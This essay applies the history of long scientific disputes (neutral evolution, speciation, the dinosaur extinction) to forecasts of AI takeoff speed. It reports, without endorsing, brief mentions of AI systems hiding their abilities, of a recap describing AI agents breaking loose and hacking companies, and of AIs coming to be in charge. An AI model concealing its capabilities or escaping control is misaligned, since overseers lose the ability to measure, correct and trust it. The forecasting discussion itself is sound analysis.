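# Why some empirical disputes never resolve, and what that implies for debates about AI takeoff

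## What is in dispute about AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one, and people have argued since the 1960s about whether it would be quick or slow, smooth or sudden. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and some of them expect takeoff within a year or so. All sides say that evidence should settle the matter, but they still disagree after a good deal of it has come in.

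The dispute could stay open however much more evidence arrives, as others have. Palaeontologists have argued for more than forty years over what killed the dinosaurs, and economists have argued for even longer over how a minimum wage affects jobs. Both groups work largely in observational science, which must mostly rely on the cases the world supplies because it cannot run the decisive experiment. Nobody can repeat the end of the Cretaceous without the asteroid. Takeoff, if it comes, will probably happen only once, so researchers won't be able to repeat it with fewer chips and compare the results.

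Whether the takeoff dispute resembles those older ones depends on what the parties disagree about. Much of the disagreement over speed is about what to time.

### What to time

The classic definition of takeoff speed is based on capability. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gives it as the time from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual job a person can) to superintelligence, but finds both terms vague. It is unclear, for example, how far above people an AI has to be to count as superintelligent. Cotra would rather measure progress in the physical world, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields in 2028, how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years, will each calendar year then bring? Two people may agree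 on 2028 but answer "two" and "a hundred". Cotra suspects that many of those who worry little about catastrophic risk expect AGI very soon but a transformed physical world very much later, which means they believe in a slow takeoff whether or not they use the term.

Economic output gives a measure of takeoff speed that a statistical office could calculate. The best-known version comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a long account of the debate. Under this definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so a four-year doubling, which means growth of about 19% a year, would be obvious.

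Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined takeoff differently, as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He gave about a 25% chance that this would take under one year, 50% under three and 80% under ten. For AI research alone, going from 20% of the work to 100%, his odds were 10%, 30% and 70%. The research takeoff is likely to be slower because AI will probably take over AI research ahead of the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already be a substantial help in improving AI, whereas at 20% of AI research it would have only begun to help. Davidson's odds of a takeoff in under three years are therefore 50% or 30% depending on the definition, though his beliefs are the same. These odds cover only what AI could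 do, and he guessed that putting well-behaved AI to actual use in nearly all tasks would take something like ten years.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, works with a ladder of milestones, which recur in most of the current forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines them:

- An automated coder can replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI.
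- A superhuman AI researcher makes the company's human researchers obsolete as well. Besides coding it has "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which the best humans exceed the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

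*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other events that people time, including the first impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the moment when AIs are visibly in charge. A date is also easy to confuse with a duration. A forecast of "superintelligence by 2030" doesn't specify whether takeoff lasts three months or three years, although for someone who thinks takeoff is about to start, the arrival date nearly determines the duration.

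Whether takeoff is smooth is a separate question from how fast it is. Progress can be continuous and still so fast that the whole transition takes months. Much of the early debate conflated the two questions.

### From Good to Davidson

The British statistician I. J. Good made the core argument in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The version that matters most today is the software intelligence explosion, a sustained acceleration in which AI improves AI software without needing more hardware. Good's loop can also fade if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether it accelerates or fades depends on how much better the software gets for each doubling of research effort.

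In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing many things over decades and no single decisive moment. Yudkowsky expected the transition to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. In 2018 Christiano took over the gradualist side with a post called *Takeoff Speeds*, and in late 2021 he and Yudkowsky debated the question again at length and looked for something to bet on.

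Christiano's main argument is that if someone can build an impressive thing this year, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive version last year, and that version would still have been worth a lot of money. He therefore expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to appear before AI that is great at it, with visible economic effects along the way.

Yudkowsky answered with cases where progress was not smooth. No slightly worse atomic bomb preceded the atomic bomb. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but the first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal and the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano concedes that the second example is awkward for his view, but replies that evolution was never selecting for technology or science, so large gains could go unused until they arose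 by chance. AI companies, he argues, are trying to make useful products and would find such gains early. Yudkowsky grants some of this but doubts that it is enough to justify a confident forecast of smooth progress.

Each side had a favourite reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster takes the new case to resemble. Yudkowsky's included the atomic bomb, Bitcoin, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, while Christiano's included the Industrial Revolution, chess engines, ships and computers. Astral Codex Ten uses an existing term for this exchange, "reference class tennis", and there are enough past cases for it to continue indefinitely.

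Two parts of the exchange bear directly on whether evidence could end it. The first concerns the output test. To get from "AI improves gradually" to "output doubles in four years first", Christiano has to assume that regulators will let useful AI onto the market and that AI systems will not hide what they can do. Yudkowsky disputes both assumptions. He argues that rules might keep self-driving cars off the road until after the decisive moment, and that an AI with reason to hide its abilities might do so. These are auxiliary assumptions, the background beliefs (about an instrument, for instance) that a theory needs before it predicts anything observable. They make a theory testable, but they also let its defenders blame a failed prediction on an assumption instead of the theory. If output stays flat right up to superintelligence, a gradualist can blame the regulators and still believe that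 AI improved gradually.

The other is a thought experiment that Astral Codex Ten uses to explain Yudkowsky's view. Suppose an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, and that people can measure it only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. The year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is constant, but until that last year an observer would see little change, which is roughly what someone expecting a sudden jump would also have predicted. This is underdetermination, in which the available evidence fits two or more rival theories equally well. It need not be permanent, but here it lasts until takeoff ends, which is too late to prepare.

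Davidson's 2023 report replaced the analogies with a model. It starts from the amount of computing power ("compute") needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, which nobody knows. In the model, better algorithms and bigger training runs move AI toward that requirement without any sudden jump. Both depend on research spending, through equations that economists use for growth in general, and both speed up as AI takes over part of the research. The central quantity is the gap between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year while AI crossed this gap, and might grow a hundredfold. The crossing would take just under six years at the fivefold rate and two years at the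 hundredfold rate.

This was some progress, since people could now disagree about numbers instead of chimpanzees. But some of the numbers were guesses, and others changed quickly. With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. By the end of 2025, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and algorithms were both ahead of what Davidson's model had assumed, and the updated model predicted AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

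### The positions in late 2026

Yudkowsky holds the abrupt position. He expects the first truly general AI to come from someone discovering how to make a machine think properly, and to differ from its predecessors as the first working aeroplane differed from those that never left the ground. He thinks there may be few warning signs, and that the institutions that ought to respond will still believe they have decades. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September recap one year after the book of that name, describe a period in which AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and then hacked other companies. Yudkowsky has mostly declined to put dates on takeoff. He predicts its shape, and his 2008 range of hours to years is about the closest he comes to giving a number.

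The AI Futures Project expects a continuous but very fast takeoff. Its argument depends on AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do work that improves AI systems, from coding to choosing research directions. Automating the coding speeds up research only so far, because experiments still need compute. The project expects further speedup to come from better research taste, since choosing better experiments gets more out of the same chips. If taste improves faster than new ideas become hard to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Otherwise, progress slows, and further acceleration has to wait for more hardware. Both outcomes occur in the group's simulations. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance of doing so within three years.

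The group's dates have since moved much earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid 2028 in April (AI Futures Project, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) and to November 2027 by August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). METR, an independent evaluation organisation, then published a report on the pace of work inside Anthropic. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the coder, would likely arrive during 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down by much.

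Not all of this movement came from new facts about AI. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, and its makers say that better modelling changed their views more than new data did. The group tracked METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. In April, Kokotajlo's estimate moved partly because he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The remaining distance to full coding automation is therefore a theory-laden measurement, meaning that its value depends on accepting a theory, sometimes one of those in dispute. Someone who thinks that no finite horizon is enough cannot use the same graph to measure that distance.

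Several people outside the group now have similar forecasts. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly next year. On 18 November, Mowshowitz put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

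The most striking case is Christiano, the leading gradualist, who gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*, interview of 16 November). According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano already gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance at the time of the argument with Yudkowsky, so this is a smaller change of view than it appears. World output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so if superintelligence did arrive by the end of 2027 and the economy then doubled within a year, takeoff would count as fast by the test Christiano himself proposed.

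A third group accepts that AI speeds up AI research but doubts that this can lead to runaway progress. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in late November, in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil sees the crux as whether a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of data could support something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence and puts the probability of such a speed-up in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. He still expects systems that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed, by the end of 2027.

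Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, published on 22 November, adds a second limit: an AI that excels at AI research does not yet excel at everything, and the last step may need data from fields where data is slow to collect. METR's report covered only AI research, so it gives no reason to change their mind to someone who expected progress to stall between those two points. Tadepalli also doubts how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more compute for experiments, so productivity and compute probably rose together. This would be a case of confounding, in which the effect of AI is mixed with the effect of the extra compute.

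The fourth position is that society will change about as fast as people and organisations can, and that better models will not speed them up much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restated the view on 10 November, the day of the AI Futures Project's update. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously enough to have run their own tests of it, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Their example of slow change is medicine, where an AI may find drugs very quickly but clinical trials take years. The question that interests them is how to make trials faster without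 making them unsafe.

The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would count somewhat against Erdil and Tadepalli's view, though how much would depend on what happened next. It would not refute Kapoor and colleagues. Testing their view would take longer, because we would have to see whether hospitals, courts and factories then changed as fast as the software.

### How much evidence would it take?

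Erdil and Kokotajlo, at least, use roughly the same clock, and they disagree less than one might think. Patel remarks that the two agreed on a lot more than he had expected. The standard measure of such a disagreement is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one theory than under its rival.

If a new finding has a 60% chance of appearing when a software intelligence explosion is coming within three years and a 30% chance when it is not, its likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing it doubles the odds of an explosion. Someone at 20%, the top of Erdil's range, has odds of 1 to 4. The finding raises them to 2 to 4, or 33%. A second, independent finding of the same strength raises them to 4 to 4, or 50%, which is about where Kokotajlo's range begins, so two moderately informative findings would cover the gap between the ranges.

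The arithmetic assumes that both people accept the ratio of 2. A finding that is equally probable under either theory has a ratio of 1, and even a thousand such findings would not change either person's estimate. The two may also disagree about the ratio. Suppose one forecaster starts at 50% and thinks a report of faster progress at one company is three times as likely if an explosion is coming. Another starts at 20% and thinks extra compute would have produced the same report anyway. The first moves to 75% and the second stays at 20%, so the gap between them grows from 30 points to 55, even though both read the same report and followed the same rule.

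## How do scientific disputes end?

Two forecasters who draw opposite lessons from the same report could argue indefinitely. Scientific disputes do end, though sometimes without anyone finding out who was right. The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin sorted the endings into three kinds in a chapter of Engelhardt and Caplan's *Scientific controversies* (1987). Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, summarises them as resolution, closure and abandonment.

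In a resolution, evidence and argument settle the question. For example, biologists in the 1980s and 1990s argued over why the share of G and C, two of DNA's four chemical letters, varies from about 30% to about 60% along the human genome. One camp thought this variation was an adaptation to warm blood, because mammals and birds seemed to have it while fish and amphibians did not. According to *Half a Century of Controversy* (Galtier, 2024), the cause turned out to be a bias in inheritance. When an animal carries a G or C on one chromosome and an A or T at the same place on the other, slightly more than half of its eggs or sperm receive the G or C. Those letters therefore spread whether or not they benefit the animal.

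Closure comes from outside the argument, for instance through a law or political pressure. McMullin used "closure" only for this kind of ending, while Engelhardt used it for any kind. In 1948 the Soviet leadership backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko against the country's geneticists. Many geneticists lost their posts, and open argument over Mendelian genetics stopped. The argument resumed in the 1960s, when Lysenko lost political protection. An enforced worldwide halt to AI development could have a similar effect on the takeoff dispute, because people would have less reason to argue about the speed of takeoff, though they would know no more about it.

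A dispute is abandoned when the people involved lose interest in it. Biologists, for example, have gradually been losing interest in an argument over how new species form.

### What "never resolves" can mean

Nobody can observe that a dispute will never end, so a usable criterion is that informed people have come no closer to agreement over several decades, even though relevant evidence kept arriving. This excludes disputes that are slowly narrowing, which are easy to mistake for permanent ones because the people involved can stay hostile even as they disagree about less.

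The argument over neutral evolution is a good test case. Until the late 1960s, most biologists assumed that natural selection drove changes in genes, as it drives changes in bodies. In 1968, Motoo Kimura proposed that most genetic changes that spread through a species spread by chance, a process called drift, because they neither help nor harm the organism.

Dietrich (2006), in *Three Perspectives on Neutrality and Drift in Molecular Evolution*, describes fifteen years of tests that failed to decide between the two views. One statistical test was too weak to reject neutrality, so passing it was weak evidence for neutrality. Francisco Ayala's group found that fruit flies had more genes with hardly any variation than a neutral model predicted. Jack King, a neutralist, replied that the model's other assumptions could be wrong.

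DNA sequences made better tests possible after 1985. Researchers could now separately count the differences in a gene that alter the protein and the "silent" ones that do not. Drift alone should produce about the same ratio of the two within a species as between that species and a relative. Suppose there is one protein-altering difference for every two silent ones within the species, but the ratio is one to one between the two species. Drift would then explain only half of the protein-altering differences between the two species, and researchers usually infer that selection spread the rest.

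Galtier reports that estimates of the share due to selection run from nearly zero to roughly 90%. These estimates come from different organisms, genes and methods, so the wide range doesn't by itself show a complete failure to converge. Both sides have also conceded a lot. The data contradict the founders' claim that most such changes are neutral, but they show beyond reasonable dispute that drift matters in the evolution of proteins. Researchers still have to measure how much selection and drift each contribute.

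The debate is still heated, and Galtier suspects this is partly because of the scientists' backgrounds. Those who study large vertebrates work on small populations, where drift is strong, while those who study flies or microbes see less of it. Some entered the field to understand adaptation and others to understand genomes. The disagreement narrowed anyway, so fifty years of arguing doesn't show that a dispute will never resolve. The takeoff dispute is only eighteen years old, counting from Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, and several forecasters have changed their views substantially in the last year.

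### Disputes about how often

The neutralist dispute is what philosophers call a relative frequency dispute, a type very common in biology. Everyone accepts that several causes produce a phenomenon, but they disagree about what share of cases each one accounts for. Beatty (1997), in *Why Do Biologists Argue Like They Do?*, traces these disputes to the accidents of evolution, which leave biology with few laws, if any, and often with several good theories of the same phenomenon. Kovaka (2021), in *Fighting about frequency*, finds such disputes across the sciences.

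*Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge* (Kovaka and Novick, 2024) traces the argument over how new species form through every stage of such a dispute. In allopatric speciation, a barrier such as a mountain range splits a population, and the two halves evolve apart. In sympatric speciation, a population splits without any such barrier. Biologists once accepted both. Then Ernst Mayr, in books published in 1942 and 1963, argued that sympatric speciation hardly ever happens, because the two would-be species mix their genes again as long as their members can meet and breed. He did not call it impossible, but he disputed the supposed examples, and by 1963 most biologists agreed that geographic separation was the only mechanism that mattered.

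Work by Thoday and Gibson in 1962 and by Maynard Smith in 1966 showed a way around Mayr's argument. If selection favours both extremes of a trait over the middle, a population can keep both types. If each type then starts to mate mainly with its own kind, the population can split into two species without geographic separation, a process called sympatric speciation. The early models needed very particular conditions, and most biologists concluded that the process was possible but unimportant. One obstacle was that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, which tends to separate the genes for the trait from the genes for the mating preference. Genes close together on a chromosome can avoid this separation because they tend to be inherited together. In the 1980s, new models showed that sympatric speciation needed less special conditions than people had thought, and biologists later used family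 trees based on DNA to identify actual cases.

By then the question had changed from whether sympatric speciation could happen to whether it did, and finally to how often. Between 2001 and 2012, several biologists questioned the distinction between sympatric and other speciation or urged colleagues to stop sorting speciation events into these two categories.

The cichlid fishes of Lake Victoria show why it was too simple to classify speciation as either allopatric (with geographical separation) or sympatric (without it). They are a standard example of sympatric speciation, and no mountain range divided them. But Deaven's *Relative Significance Controversies in Evolutionary Biology* describes the leading hypothesis, that groups of fish settled and bred in different habitats within the lake, which is also a kind of geographical separation. Biologists have since added intermediate categories.

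It is less certain how far interest has faded. The calls to move on are more than a decade old, and Kovaka and Novick say only that the fascination with frequency "may decrease".

### Why people give up, and what they learn

No single discovery can end a relative frequency dispute. A clear case of sympatric speciation would refute someone who thought it impossible, but someone who thinks it accounts for 5% of species can count the new case among the 5%.

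Kovaka and Novick argue that disputes can also persist because learning more about causes can make particular cases harder to explain. In 1963, a biologist who found two related species of beetle on opposite banks of a river could reasonably have concluded that the river caused the split. Once biologists learned that beetles like these could have split without a river, the same evidence was no longer enough, even if the river was in fact responsible. New evidence may favor one explanation, but the dispute reopens whenever someone thinks of another mechanism that fits the evidence equally well. For example, biologists had long argued over whether showy mating displays advertise good genes or merely satisfy arbitrary tastes. In 1984, Mary Jane West-Eberhard proposed a third possibility, that the tastes might grow out of older preferences in the animals' senses.

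Finding the answer may also not be worth the effort. Beatty doubted that it was, because the proportions are accidents of history and evolution will keep changing them. Learning that a cause explains 45% of cases instead of 55% may gain us little. Deaven replies that the figure gives a biologist a starting probability for the next case, which seems right if the figure is for the right reference class. Allopatric speciation is much more common than sympatric speciation across all living things, but sympatric speciation has a far larger share among fish in lakes crowded with close relatives. Two biologists can therefore argue over different percentages that are both correct because each describes a different group.

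Because of the speciation dispute, biologists now know much more about which kinds of selection and mating allow a population to split. In trying to show that their preferred process was common, or that the rival one was rare, they had to work out what each requires. This knowledge is useful even if nobody ever establishes what share of species arose through each process.

Kovaka and Novick hold that disputes of this kind are rarely resolved and that scientists typically abandon them. The neutralist dispute doesn't fit that description well. Dietrich wrote in 2006 that it had "depolarized", which is different from dying out, and in a later chapter, *What Is the Nature of Scientific Controversies in the Biological Sciences?* (2020), he wrote that such disputes often resolve in some middle ground. Molecular biologists kept working on their question and began to measure the answer once they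 had the necessary DNA sequences. Counting speciation events has proved much harder. Whether scientists abandon a dispute may therefore depend less on the form of the question than on whether anyone finds a good way to measure the shares.

### The disputes nobody remembers

Disputes become famous partly by staying open, so the famous ones are a poor sample of disputes in general. An article in The Conversation on why scientific controversies seem to go on forever discusses fluoridation, pesticides and nuclear power, which people have fought over since the 1950s and 1960s. It cites sociologists' finding that new evidence seldom makes much difference. That may well be true of these three, in which values and money matter a great deal, but any controversy still going after sixty years is necessarily one that evidence has not ended.

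Counting only the disputes that are open now can make long disputes look much more common than they are. Suppose ten disputes begin in a field every year, of which nine last one year and the tenth lasts forty. After forty years, 9 short disputes and 40 long ones will be open at any given time. About 80% of the open disputes will be long, although 90% of all disputes end within a year.

McMullin's definition narrows the sample further, because it counts a disagreement as a scientific controversy only when substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides. A disagreement that one good experiment settles in a month may never qualify, and historians are unlikely to write books about it.

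So we cannot use the disputes over the dinosaurs and the minimum wage to estimate how likely a new dispute is to stay open. To estimate that, someone would have to list disputes as they began and follow them all. We can still learn from long disputes how a dispute stays open, if we compare them with disputes that evidence settled. Suppose the parties fought over measurements in 80% of the disputes that lasted, but also in 60% of those that ended. Finding the same fight in the takeoff dispute would then favour its lasting by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

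### Is takeoff a yes-or-no question?

Part of the takeoff dispute is a yes-or-no question. Yudkowsky expects someone to discover how to make a machine think properly, and there may or may not be such a discovery to make. Most of the others disagree about degree. Kokotajlo, Erdil, and Kapoor and colleagues all take seriously that AI can speed up AI research, and all see something that could hold progress back, whether compute, data or institutions. Like the biologists, they have largely stopped asking what is possible, and now disagree about how much each of these constraints will slow progress.

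Unlike the biologists, people debating AI takeoff have no set of cases to count. Deaven separates disputes over how often each cause operates from disputes over how strong each cause is. When several causes act together on a single event, people can only dispute how strong each one is. Takeoff would be a single event with several causes slowing it, so the history of relative frequency disputes applies to it imperfectly.

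The strength of causes is also hard to compare. In Deaven's example, male prairie dogs may leave home to avoid inbreeding or to find food. Suppose they leave with probability 0.9 when they have many relatives nearby and food is short, 0.4 when they have few relatives nearby and food is short, and 0.7 when they have many relatives nearby and food is plentiful. Relatives then make a difference of 0.5 and food a difference of 0.2, so inbreeding is the stronger influence. This comparison requires changing one factor while holding the other fixed, but AI takeoff will happen under only one combination of compute, data and institutions.

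The question looks like it has a yes-or-no answer because the amounts combine into a quantity with a threshold. Let r be the number of doublings of software quality that follow from one doubling of research input, and suppose that each doubling of software quality also doubles research input. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. A tight enough bottleneck can push r below 1, so a disagreement about amounts can become a disagreement about whether there will be an explosion at all.

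Two people who both predict no explosion may still expect very different futures, because the value of r matters a great deal even below the threshold. After all later rounds of feedback, one extra doubling of outside research input yields r/(1 − r) doublings of software quality. That is one doubling at r = 0.5 and nine doublings, or a factor of 512, at r = 0.9.

Biologists could lose interest in how often species form without a geographic barrier, but takeoff forecasters will find it harder to drop their question because they have put dates on it. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave their odds that ten years of progress would happen within six months at some point in the next three years. By the end of 2029 they should know whether it did, provided they can agree on what counts as ten years of progress. If it didn't, they could still argue about whether compute, data or a deliberate slowdown was responsible.

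## Can a handful of unrepeatable cases decide between theories?

A dispute can be resolved even without repeatable cases. The extinction that killed the dinosaurs happened only once, as takeoff would, and geologists now agree on much of what took place 66 million years ago.

### How one case can be enough

The philosopher Carol Cleland argues for optimism because past events tend to leave far more evidence than anyone needs to infer them. Cleland's example, in *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, is an explosive volcanic eruption, which leaves ash, broken rock, solidified magma and a large crater. A small part of that evidence is enough to infer the eruption, so geologists are confident that a huge one took place at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago. Predicting the next eruption of Vesuvius is much harder, because it depends on many conditions and volcanologists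 do not know all of them.

*Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (Cleland, 2011) says that historical research usually goes through two stages. Researchers propose many explanations for some puzzling traces, then search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than its rivals do. A smoking gun is an observation with a very high likelihood ratio. One observation with a ratio of 100 moves the odds further than eleven independent observations with a ratio of 1.5 each, so a science with a single case can do well if it finds a smoking gun.

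Derek Turner, also a philosopher, was more pessimistic, because nature destroys evidence too. A ball dropped from anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and nobody can tell from its resting place where it started. Turner called a question locally underdetermined if neither the available evidence nor considerations such as simplicity favour one answer, and if what scientists know about the processes involved gives them some reason to think that future evidence won't either. In 2005 Turner gave the colour of dinosaurs as an example and predicted that scientists would probably never learn it.

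Three years later they began to learn it. Jakob Vinther, then a graduate student, thought of looking in fossils for melanosomes, the tiny structures that hold pigment in skin and feathers. In The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*, Vinther recalls that everyone thought the idea was a whim. In living birds, the shape and packing of melanosomes vary with colour, and in 2010 two teams used that relation to infer the colours of dinosaurs. *Sinosauropteryx* probably had reddish-brown stripes on its tail, and *Anchiornis* had a grey body with a reddish crown.

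Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, concedes the bet but denies that it supports optimism in general. Palaeontologists had known about fossil feathers since 1861, but nobody had thought to look for melanosomes, so the prediction was reasonable at the time. The success is also incomplete. The skin of featherless dinosaurs may hold too little variety of melanosomes to reveal its colour, and two teams disagree about the wings of *Archaeopteryx*, one finding black feathers and the other light feathers with dark edges. The amount of surviving evidence varies from question to question, and researchers have to find it out each time. Turner also thinks that never making such bets would be too cautious. Anyone who says that a dispute will never resolve is partly predicting what instruments people will invent.

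### What the asteroid evidence settled

Before 1980, palaeontologists took many explanations of the end-Cretaceous extinction seriously, including disease, climate change, a nearby supernova, volcanoes and a meteorite. Most suspected they would never know which was right. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long it had taken to form the thin layer of clay that marks the end of the Cretaceous all over the world. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but arrives in meteoritic dust at a steady, known rate. The clay held thirty times as much iridium as the limestone on either side, which was far more than dust could explain.

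The iridium eliminated most of the candidates but not volcanoes, which can bring up material from deep in the Earth, where iridium is less scarce. India's Deccan Traps, an enormous region of solidified lava, date from about the right time. The likelihood ratio was therefore high for impact against disease but much closer to 1 for impact against volcanoes. In 1984, Bohor and colleagues reported that the clay contained quartz grains with crossed sets of parallel fractures, which take enormous pressure to make. People then knew of such grains only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions, so the quartz favored impact over volcanoes. Some volcanologists thought violent eruptions might make them too, but fieldwork did not support this.

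The most famous piece of evidence, the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, mattered less. Geologists identified the crater, which is roughly 200 km across, after the iridium and the quartz had already convinced most of them. As Cleland points out, a local crater alone would have been weak evidence about a global extinction. Failing to find one would also have been weak evidence against an impact, because most of the planet is ocean and the movement of the sea floor would almost certainly have destroyed a crater there.

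Evidence that something hit the Earth did not establish that the impact killed the dinosaurs. In the early 1980s, the fossil record was too coarse to distinguish species that died out within a few years from species that died out over 10,000 or even 500,000 years. Some fossils seemed to show that extinctions were well under way before the impact. Palaeontologists re-examined the rocks on either side of the clay and found that ammonites, shelled relatives of the squid, continue right up to it and then disappear. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant up to the clay, and fern spores take over above it. Ferns quickly colonise devastated ground, as they did after Mount St Helens erupted. Most palaeontologists then accepted that the impact had caused the extinction, persuaded this time by a large and varied body of evidence rather than one spectacular find.

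### What remains disputed about the Deccan eruptions

In 2010, 41 authors published a review in *Science* concluding that the impact had triggered the extinction. Currie's *Consensus Schmosensus* describes the sceptical replies published with it, including one from vertebrate specialists who complained that the review had left out their fossils. The geologist Gerta Keller goes furthest, arguing that the impact came tens to hundreds of thousands of years before the extinction and played no part in it. She argues that the two seem simultaneous only because her colleagues redefined the end of the Cretaceous as the layer with impact debris in it. That would be a serious circularity if the date were the only evidence, but the pollen also disappears at that layer, however the boundary is defined.

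Most of the dispute has shifted from whether the impact was necessary for the extinction to whether it was sufficient. Currie compares the 2010 review with one that dinosaur specialists published in 2015. The specialists agreed that dinosaurs would probably have survived without the impact, but suggested that swings in climate and sea level, and a loss of variety among large plant-eaters, might have made them more vulnerable.

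If the eruptions weakened life before the impact, a lot of gas must have escaped by then, so geologists have tried to date the lava. Earlier work had put about 80% of it before the impact. In 2019, *The eruptive tempo of Deccan volcanism in relation to the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, by Sprain, Renne and colleagues, reported 19 new high-precision dates and put about 75% of it afterwards. In 2025, Kale and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Creisler (2025), *Deccan volcanism contribution to K-Pg mass extinction (free pdf)*, put about 70% of it before. The two studies' estimates of the lava that came after the impact are close, at about 435,000 cubic kilometres in the 2019 study and 450,000 in the 2025 one, but their estimates of the lava that came before are about 124,000 and 1,050,000.

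Even perfect dates for the Deccan lava might not settle whether the eruptions caused the extinction, because the suspected cause is volcanic gas. Sprain and colleagues found that the largest changes in climate before the extinction coincided with the smallest eruptions, while the much larger flows after the impact had little visible effect. Either the eruptions did not cause those changes, or the gas did not escape in proportion to the lava. The second is quite possible, since magma can release gas underground without erupting. But it also lets someone who blames the volcanoes keep the theory whatever the dates turn out to be.

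Records of past climate avoid this problem because they show the gas's effects. Westerhold, Dallanave and colleagues (2025), in *Earth orbital rhythms links timing of Deccan trap volcanism phases*, used osmium in marine sediments to tie phases of the eruptions to changes in the global climate, so the eruptions did affect the climate. But their timing counts against them as the cause of the extinction. Hull, Bornemann and colleagues (2020), in *On impact and volcanism across the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, concluded from temperature records and carbon cycle models that the major release of gas began and ended distinctly before the impact.

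O’Connor, Jerrett and colleagues (2024), in *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event*, reached a similar conclusion from fossil peat at two American sites 750 km apart. Bacteria in peat adjust the fats in their membranes to the temperature, so the surviving fats record past temperatures. At both sites, the climate cooled by 2–5°C about 30,000 years before the extinction, which is when the eruptions peaked by one set of dates. It was warm again within about 10,000 years. At one site, 15 of the 17 kinds of flowering plant present before the cold spell lasted at least until the impact.

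The fossil record is consistent with this. *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* (2026), an essay on a geology blog, points out that Kale and colleagues took their climate curves from studies that found little effect on marine life. Some plankton became smaller and others moved, but none of the well-studied marine groups shows increased extinction in the last few hundred thousand years of the Cretaceous. This is strong evidence against a mass extinction already in progress, but weaker evidence about whether the same impact would have killed fewer species without the eruptions. Answering that would take a model, because no rocks record that scenario.

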